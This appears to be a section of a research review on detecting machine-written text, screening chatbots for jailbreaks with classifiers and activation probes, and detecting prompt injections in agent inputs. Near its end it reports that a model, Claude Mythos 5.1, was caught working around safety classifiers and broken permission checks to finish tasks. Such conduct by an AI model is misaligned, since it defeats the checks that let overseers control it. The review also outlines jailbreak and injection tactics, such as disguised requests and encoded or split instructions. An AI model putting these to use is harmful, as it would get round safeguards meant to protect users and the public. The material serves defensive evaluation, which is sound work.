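| | Log-likelihood of the text | Log-likelihoods of the copies | Average of the copies | d |
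|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text | −200 | −212, −215, −218 | −215 | 15 |
| Human text | −240 | −239, −243, −244 | −242 | 2 |

The machine-written text is about three million (e^15) times as probable as a typical altered copy. The human text is only about seven (e^2) times as probable as its copies, and one of those copies is more probable than the original. Any threshold between 2 and 15 on the difference in natural-log probability separates the two texts.

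### Why the smaller detectors did better

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran this test on text from 15 generators, using 23 detector models with between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For each generator, they mixed 300 human passages with 300 machine-written ones. To produce the machine-written passages, they had the generator continue the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each human passage.

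OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, was the best fully trained detector overall, with an average AUROC of 0.92. OPT-6.7B, from the same family and more than 50 times as large, averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. On text from ChatGPT, OPT-125M reached 0.81 and OPT-6.7B reached 0.58.

The large model, OPT-6.7B, detected its own text well, reaching 0.91, but had trouble with text from other models. The team found the reason in the scores. All the detectors tended to give high scores to text from models their own size or larger, and lower scores to text from smaller models. Nearly every generator is at least as large as OPT-125M, so that detector gives high scores to nearly all machine-written text. OPT-6.7B gives high scores to text from fewer generators. It also fits human writing better, so it scores human passages higher than the small model does. In the invented example,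 a large detector might give the human text a 9 and a small generator's text a 7, and no threshold would then classify both correctly.

Experiments with partly trained models support this explanation. The final version of a model was consistently the worst detector, and the best was one saved partway through training. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that a model that has not yet fitted its training data closely classifies a wider range of text as similar to its own. If so, small models detect machine-written text well because they, like partly trained models, fit language loosely.

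The result is less favorable to small detectors than it sounds, because the method also relied on a larger model. T5-3B, which wrote the altered copies, has about three billion parameters, some 24 times as many as OPT-125M. When smaller models wrote the copies, the copies were clumsy, so every original looked good by comparison and human text became harder to tell from machine-written text.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, object that AUROC gives equal weight to the whole range of false positive rates, including rates that no school or journal could accept. In a later test, RADAR, a detector trained on another model's output, had an AUROC of 0.898 on one model's text but caught only 17% of that text when limited to flagging 1% of human writing. An AUROC of 0.81 on ChatGPT's text is therefore scientifically interesting, but it is little evidence that the detector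 was usable in practice.

### Detection without understanding

OPT-125M could detect text from a far more capable model because the test checks only whether the choice of words looks like a machine's, not whether the text is true, well argued or meant to mislead.

An even simpler detector also works on text from recent models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. One of their detectors only checks which words occur in each sentence and compares them with the words typical of people and of a given model. It has no neural network and does not represent what an abstract is about. When trained on text from the same model version it was tested on, it caught a median of 92.9% of the rewrites while flagging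 about 1% of human abstracts.

This kind of detection is easy because the generator leaves a trace in its text regardless of the text's purpose. For the same reason, the trace can't show whether a text is honest, since it appears in a model's honest and fraudulent articles alike and is absent from lies written by people. Zellers and colleagues noted that their detectors relied on patterns in the wording and did not weigh evidence, as a person checking a story would. The success of small models here is therefore no reason to expect a small model to recognize a large model's lies or sabotage.

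It also leaves the detector with no other signal to use if the trace fades. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes this as a basic limit on scoring text with a substitute model when the generator is unknown. By its account, detection gets harder for every detector of this type once machine output varies as much as human writing does. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, points out that loosening the detection threshold cannot restore a signal that rewriting has removed.

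### The trace in newer and rewritten text

In 2024 the statistical detectors still looked strong on ordinary machine-written text. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human writing. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that two related models assign to a text, caught 79.6% of unaltered machine text and 91.9% of GPT-4's text. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of the curvature test, caught 73.6% overall.

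These rates were fragile. On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT went from catching everything to catching nothing when the generator and its settings changed. Deliberately altering the text reduced Binoculars' rate to 37.7% in the worst case, and reduced the rate of Originality, a commercial detector, from 85.0% to 9.3%. But an alteration that defeated one detector did not always defeat another, and some made the text easier to detect. When a paraphrasing model reworded the texts, Originality's rate rose to 96.7%. Dugan and colleagues suggest that rewording can bring a text closer to a detector's training data. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use therefore can't be sure that a rewrite will help.

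The public detectors hardly work on Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts. The table gives the median across the 23 model versions, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

| Detector | Share of rewrites caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector from 2019 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| RADAR | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| Binoculars | 2.5% | 0.67 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.3% | 0.65 |

Binoculars caught 91.9% of GPT-4's text in the 2024 study and 0.1% of its rewritten abstracts in the 2026 study, so newer generators can't be the only cause of the collapse. The stricter threshold accounts for some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the task, since a model that rewrites a person's abstract keeps much of its content and technical vocabulary, and scientific prose may score differently on these detectors than news or recipes. Newer models matter too. Binoculars caught 30.3% of the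 rewrites by Meta's Llama 4 and none of those by GPT-5.

Small models have also lost their advantage in at least one statistical method. *Variation is the Key* (2026) presents VaryBalance, a detector that scores a text using rewritten versions of it, and tests it with scoring models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the scoring model made little difference on older benchmarks, but larger models did clearly better on text from more recent generators. VaryBalance is not the curvature test, so this does not refute the 2023 result, but it shows that smaller scoring models are not better in general.

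### Trained detectors and new model releases

A small detector can do very well if it is trained on examples of the text it needs to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno's main detectors had 125 million parameters. When trained on rewrites by the same generator version they were tested on, they caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. A very large capability gap between generator and detector made almost no difference.

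But new models appear before anyone has collected examples of their writing. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno tested detectors on each model version after training them only on earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of 20 versions, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. For Llama 4, one release earlier, they had caught 99.2%. Detection fell this far on the newer models even though no one in the experiment was trying to evade it.

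The more two versions' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85 across all pairs). This fits the failures on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose word frequencies differed most from those of their nearest predecessors. Detectors trained on any of the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by the older GPT-4, so an operator can't simply replace old training examples with new ones.

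Keeping a detector for every version increases false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 side by side and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The false alarms overlapped; if they had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included examples of them.

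Commercial detectors face the same choice, and their errors can affect whether a paper gets reviewed. In 2026 the NeurIPS conference used one of them, Pangram, on one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions without review. Pangram prioritizes avoiding false accusations. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% on GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% on Muse-Glimmer's.

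### Large models take the lead

By late 2026, the strongest general-purpose models could match specialized detectors with only a prompt. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a newer version than the one discussed above, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One co-author works for Pangram's maker, but the finding that general models match Pangram does not favor the company.

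Accuracy at this task rose with general ability, correlating at 0.94 with a broad index of capability across 61 models. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This trend also explains why *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reached a different conclusion about prompting. The prompted models it tested were older and weaker, such as GPT-4o-mini, and reached an AUROC of at most about 0.91. Small trained detectors reached at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but all of them got worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

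The reversal since 2023 involves a different kind of test, so it does not mean that the old one now favors large models. A prompted model reads the text and answers a question about it, whereas OPT-125M only supplied probabilities. Recent large models have probably also been trained on more machine-written text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. They offer this exposure as a likely cause of the reversal but did not test it directly.

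These models seem to lose less accuracy on text from new generators than trained detectors do. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. The models also flagged 0.5% to 5% of the recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, but this result is harder to interpret because nobody could confirm who had written the articles.

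Rewritten text is still harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the machine's part 81% of the time, compared with 96.5% for fully machine-written text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, recognized it 62% of the time. Some of these misses are debatable because the benchmarks count even very light edits as machine prose. In one set, the edits change only about 2% of the words.

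In the opposite case, people wrote stories in their own words from ideas that a model had supplied, so the wording carried no trace of the machine. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a machine in 98% of these stories, against 68% for IdeaLens, a detector trained for the purpose. Other leading models did much worse, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 64% and Gemini 4 Argon at 30%, so general ability alone does not guarantee success. A detector has to consider what these stories contain, such as a stock plot or a moral stated outright, because counting words is not enough.

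Detecting machine-written text with a large model can cost less than using a specialized product. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. A buyer can therefore afford a strong detector, but the price difference doesn't show whether a weak one would be good enough.

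## Classifiers that screen a chatbot for jailbreaks

Because jailbreaks get around a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests, some developers add a separate classifier to block what the chatbot lets through. This is harder than detecting machine-written text, because the classifier has to identify what a text is about while people try to fool it. It also has to use little compute, because it runs on every message. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example, though nearly all the evidence about them comes from Anthropic.

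### Written rules and machine-made examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An amateur trying to make such a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a single answer would be of little use. The system can therefore do its job even if it lets an occasional harmful reply through.

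The team built the classifiers in four steps:

1. People write a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
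4. The team trains two language models on the results, adding a large pool of harmless conversations so that they do not learn to block everything that sounds like chemistry.

One of the two models, the *input classifier*, screens the user's message. It is trained to block both forbidden questions and attempts to agree on a code that would make the reply unreadable to anyone who had not seen the message. The other, the *output classifier*, screens the reply as the chatbot generates it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold.

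The system has to cut off a flagged reply quickly because the user has already seen everything before that point. In an early test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the team discovered the error.

### Three tests of the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as *red teaming*. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. At full detail, none contained more than five.

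Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that earned points by being very long. The leaks were therefore probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

But this prototype was unfit to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. It also took a lot of compute, since its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they screened.

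The team then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that in a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of computation by 23.7%.

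The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, an increase Anthropic could not distinguish from chance. The increase was larger on chemistry questions. The 4.4% comes from a static test. Anthropic had also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of its jailbreak prompts as possible within limits on false alarms, which may make the result look better than it should.

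A week-long public challenge in February 2025 brought in adaptive attackers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful methods included role-play and disguising the language.

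The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. But a determined group could keep trying for more than a week, and might be more motivated than participants competing for a top prize of $20,000.

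### Judging the reply in context

The successor system was a response to attacks on the old one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for messages and replies. Some attacks broke up a forbidden request so that the message looked harmless. Others disguised the reply so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which had not seen the question.

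An *exchange classifier* addresses this problem by reading the reply together with the conversation that led to it. A reader needs to see the question to understand a reply like "yes, the second one." Similarly, a reader can understand a disguised answer by seeing the user's message, if that message explains the disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting *high-risk* jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that get more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against an exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because it used a model the size of Haiku to read both messages and replies, while the separate classifiers used a smaller model for replies.

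### A cheap first stage and its savings

To reduce computation, the team added a first classifier that takes less compute to run. It reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little computation but does not lead to a refusal, so this stage can flag far more harmless traffic than a classifier that blocks people directly.

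In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are attacks. The strong classifier costs one cent per exchange, catches 95% of attacks and would wrongly flag 1,000 harmless exchanges if it screened every exchange. The cheap classifier costs a twentieth of a cent per exchange. It passes 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless exchanges on to the strong classifier, including 600 of those 1,000. The two classifiers are assumed to miss attacks independently.

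| | Strong classifier reads everything | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the strong classifier reads | 1,000,000 | about 50,100 |
| Cost of the first stage | none | $500 |
| Cost of the strong classifier | $10,000 | about $500 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | about $1,000 |
| Attacks caught | 95 | about 93 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 1,000 | 600 |

The operator saves 90% of the cost and blocks fewer harmless exchanges, but misses about two more attacks. The strong classifier never checks what the first stage lets through, so the system cannot catch more than 98% of attacks, however good the strong classifier is. An attacker who learns to fool the cheap classifier does not have to fool the strong one.

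If the first stage uses *a* units of compute per exchange, the second uses *b*, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average compute per exchange is *a* + *e* × *b*. In the team's first two-stage system, *a* was about a third of *b* and *e* was about 10%, so the average was about 0.43 *b*, and the first stage accounted for more than three quarters of it. Sending even less traffic to the second stage would have saved little, so the next improvement had to come from a first stage that used much less compute.

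This two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but more efficient software and a newer model alone account for a threefold reduction. Red teamers in the bounty program found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Outside the program, however, experts found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes on the guarded model

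The first stage that takes the least compute reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. As a language model processes each token, it computes many thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations. The probes in this system multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability of harm.

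Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters instead takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is awkward because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The team gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm.

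A probe that used activations from every layer of the guarded model missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. It did better than the small classifier previously used as the first stage and almost as well as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the test was static, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the Haiku classifier's at 45%.

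| System | Cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains the saving in the last step. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055 *b*. This is 7.9 times less than 0.43 *b*, in line with the roughly eightfold saving the team reports. The team's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older design, which uses less compute than the exchange classifier, the reduction is about 29-fold.

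The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial run. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the improvement does not come from the new design. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

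Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. No jailbreak got all eight answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. If it and the older design were equally vulnerable on each attempt, a result at least this favorable to the new system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

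### Why a cheap detector can do well here

These classifiers only check whether a reply gives certain kinds of help with certain weapons, not whether it is true or what the user intends. Most conversations are nowhere near that subject, which keeps false alarms rare overall. Classification is harder in neighboring subjects, where a chemist or biologist may ask much the same questions as an attacker. Restricting a classifier to a narrow subject does not help it detect lies or sabotage, which can be about anything.

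The training data also narrows the gap between a small detector and a strong model. The team instructs a language model to make each example either harmful or harmless, and so gets many labeled cases without waiting for real attacks. A small model can learn distinctions from these cases that it might not have drawn by itself. Nakajima and Mizuno's small detectors of machine-written abstracts also benefited from labeled examples, but they failed when a new model wrote differently.

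Training data for jailbreaks is similarly limited to the kinds of attack its makers thought of. The prompts in the 2025 automated test included some kinds that were missing from the training data, and the classifiers still stopped most of them, but the attacks that led to the 2026 redesign got through. Larger classifiers were also consistently harder to fool when Sharma and colleagues trained five sizes on the same data.

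A classifier that reads the chatbot's output gives the defender another chance to stop a jailbreak, because an attacker who disguises the question still has to get the answer past it. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, 14% succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training, 2% when the team added the input classifier and 0.5% when it added the output classifier as well. Probes may have a further advantage, since the chatbot has to interpret a disguised question before answering it, and its activations may reflect the meaning more plainly than the text does. Cunningham and colleagues showed that probes make different errors from separate classifiers, but did not establish that this explains the difference.

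Seeing the chatbot's output helps a classifier less if the chatbot and the attacker can communicate in a way the classifier cannot understand. A stronger chatbot can presumably disguise its messages in more elaborate ways, and one of the proofs discussed later concerns filters that are weaker than the model they guard.

Finally, the attacker needs useful answers, but disguising a request makes the chatbot's task harder and its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that used disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, which is little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

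An attack is harder when it requires many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, however, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can use it again. The attacker may also fill the remaining gaps from books or other models.

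The difference between 32.3% and 49% shows that some disguises do much less damage than others, so attackers can search for the less damaging ones. More capable chatbots may also remain useful under a disguise that would severely impair a weaker one. This protection doesn't extend to every attack on a language model. For example, an instruction planted in a web page may need to trigger only one simple action, which takes little of the model's ability.

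### Misuse filters in late 2026

Anthropic now relies on these filters to control access to its strongest models. In June 2026 it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and the development of rival frontier models. When a classifier detects its subject, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

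A false alarm under this arrangement usually makes the user's answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05%, because it counts sessions instead of queries and covers more subjects.

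The system card rated breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have done it with a prompt soon after the launch, but that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. A jailbreak technique also led the US to impose export controls on the models, which returned on July 1 with another classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new attacks.

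The company loosened the biology filter within two months because false alarms were a serious problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut blocks by about 85%, although the filter still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped work the company was willing to allow.

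For cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, was better at hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work as a result. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model still reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

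The same card reports that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete the user's task. These and a few related behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The red-teaming exercises did not include the model itself as an adversary, but a classifier designed to stop users from getting forbidden help may also have to stop the model from bypassing it.

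The filters were still a condition of public access in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model and says Fable's safeguards made it possible to offer that model to everyone. Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

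A filter can fall below the required standard without getting worse, because each missed attack can do more harm when the model it protects is more capable. Suppose a new model's help is ten times as dangerous as the old one's and attackers try equally often. A filter that used to stop 99% of attacks would have to stop 99.9% to keep the expected harm the same. Lowering the blocking threshold to reach 99.9% would also block more legitimate questions from chemists, biologists and security engineers.

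## Detectors of instructions hidden in web pages and documents

A jailbreak filter can look for a few forbidden subjects, but a prompt injection can contain any instruction. A web page, e-mail or calendar entry that an AI agent reads may include an instruction to forward a file or recommend a product. The user could legitimately have asked for either. The instruction is an attack because somebody else wrote it, and the wording may not show who did.

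### Whose instructions count

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tests whether detectors take a sentence's context into account. For example, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk utility's manual but hostile in a news snippet that an assistant has just retrieved. Rai built 120 pairs that each put the same sentence in a harmless and a hostile setting, and counted how often a detector labeled both correctly. A detector that considered only the sentence would give both halves the same label and never get a pair right, while random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

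| Detector | Reads the user's question too | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's model, 0.5 billion parameters | Yes | 75% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | No | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety model | No | 27% |
| Keyword filter | No | 17.5% |

Access to the user's question probably explains only part of the lead of Rai's model. Unlike the others, it was trained on synthetic examples made by the same process as the test. When Rai hid the retrieved text from the model, it caught no attacks, while access to the question mainly reduced false alarms.

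Instructions to an agent are ranked, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in the material the agent reads. According to *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector has to work out whether a lower-ranked text contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, an instruction that serves it, or no instruction. For example, a grammar tool that returns the advice "simplify complex sentences" is giving an instruction that helps with the editing the user asked for, but many detectors would flag it because they look only for the presence of an instruction.

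Even a detector that knows the user's request may lack the facts it needs. If an e-mail says the finance department has changed its procedure, only someone who knows the company can tell whether that is true. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares catching well-developed attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### What each kind of detector reads

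The simplest detectors are rules that search a text for suspicious phrases. They are fast, but an attacker can avoid the phrases. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran one set of rules on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle planted instructions without such words.

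Small classifiers trained on labeled examples can recognize reworded attacks. Most have fewer than 400 million parameters, process a short stretch of text at a time, and never receive the user's request. Many build on DeBERTa-v3, an open language model from Microsoft.

A third option is to prompt a large general-purpose model with a written policy, the suspect text and, if the operator supplies it, the user's request. This costs far more per page. Jia and colleagues instead use the internal workings of the guarded model, much as the probes in Anthropic's jailbreak filter do. Their classifier measures attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each part of its input. Attention to the user's request was weaker when the text contained a conflicting instruction.

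### A classifier that caught every attack

A detector can easily reach a high catch rate if false alarms aren't counted. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) created 5,441 synthetic prompts to test whether classifiers recognize hostile intent or only the context in which it usually appears. Most of the prompts pair a task, such as summarizing, with a short document. Both harmless and hostile instructions appear inside the document and after it, so a detector using position alone would be right only 54.4% of the time.

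The test portion has 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. Akhi ran several classifiers on it, including one from the company deepset, and compared them with a rule that flags everything. These are the counts behind Akhi's results:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 811 (100%) | 418 (100%) | 66.0% |
| deepset's classifier | 811 (100%) | 332 (79.4%) | 71.0% |
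| ProtectAI's classifier, version 2 | 743 (91.6%) | 11 (2.6%) | 98.5% |
| Akhi's own classifier | 533 (65.7%) | 24 (5.7%) | 95.7% |

The deepset classifier has the highest true positive rate, but it is barely better than flagging everything. It flagged all 322 harmless prompts that paired a document with a legitimate instruction, and all 323 attacks built the same way. On this kind of input, which matters most for an agent, its verdict therefore gave no information about whether an instruction was hostile. Almost all the harmless prompts it correctly left unflagged were ordinary questions with no document attached.

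The same classifier caught 98.3% of the attacks in deepset's own public test data and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts. Its developers had trained it on other examples from that collection.

Every detector's precision is also inflated on Akhi's test, because two thirds of the prompts are attacks. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. Agents may encounter injections more often than that, since attackers presumably choose pages that agents will visit. But at the survey's rate, even ProtectAI's classifier would raise about 2,900 false alarms for each attack it caught.

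### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Over-flagging is worst for people who write about security. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors and a set of rules, and fixed every threshold before running the harder tests. Their most accurate detector was a DeBERTa-v3 model that they had trained on about 27,000 prompts. On test prompts similar to its training data, it could catch 98.4% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, its false positive rate depended heavily on what the harmless text looked like:

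| Harmless text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1.2% |
| Prompts about security and AI instructions, from public collections | 31.4% |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 48.1% |
| Prompts from the two previous groups, in an unfamiliar format | 81.1% |

The last three rates come from stress tests, so they show which users the detector would obstruct but do not predict the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. A simpler model that weighs individual words and word pairs gave an attack score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking.

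A higher threshold does not solve the problem, because the detector gave some harmless prompts very high scores. In one training run, about a third of the difficult harmless prompts scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold that kept F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, at 0.95 or higher. The lowest false positive rate on the public security prompts averaged 22.6%.

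Adding training data helped only on prompts similar to those added. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts containing security vocabulary, the share of harmless prompts flagged by the model fell from 48.1% to 0.1% for those written to resemble attacks, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% for those from public collections. Varying the number of added examples, up to all 419, made no clear difference. Adding harmless examples from the public collections might have worked better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

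False alarms also add up, since one agent task may involve many documents and tool results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed simulated office, travel and banking tasks from the benchmark AgentDojo without any attacks. A classifier called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool results, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged message only confirmed that a password had been updated.

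Detectors can avoid over-flagging on this scale, however. Horizon-Labs, a small detector trained on the kind of text agents read, flagged none of the same tool results and 0.7% of those in τ-bench, a second benchmark that simulates customer service.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Detectors can flag harmless text that their developers did not anticipate, and they can also miss unanticipated attacks. To measure how often a classifier misses such attacks, Akhi withheld three types from its training data: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random sample of prompts like its training data, but 75.5% accurate on the test with the withheld types. In repeated runs, it caught every attack of the familiar types but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Neither a larger model nor more examples of the familiar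 attacks consistently improved the results.

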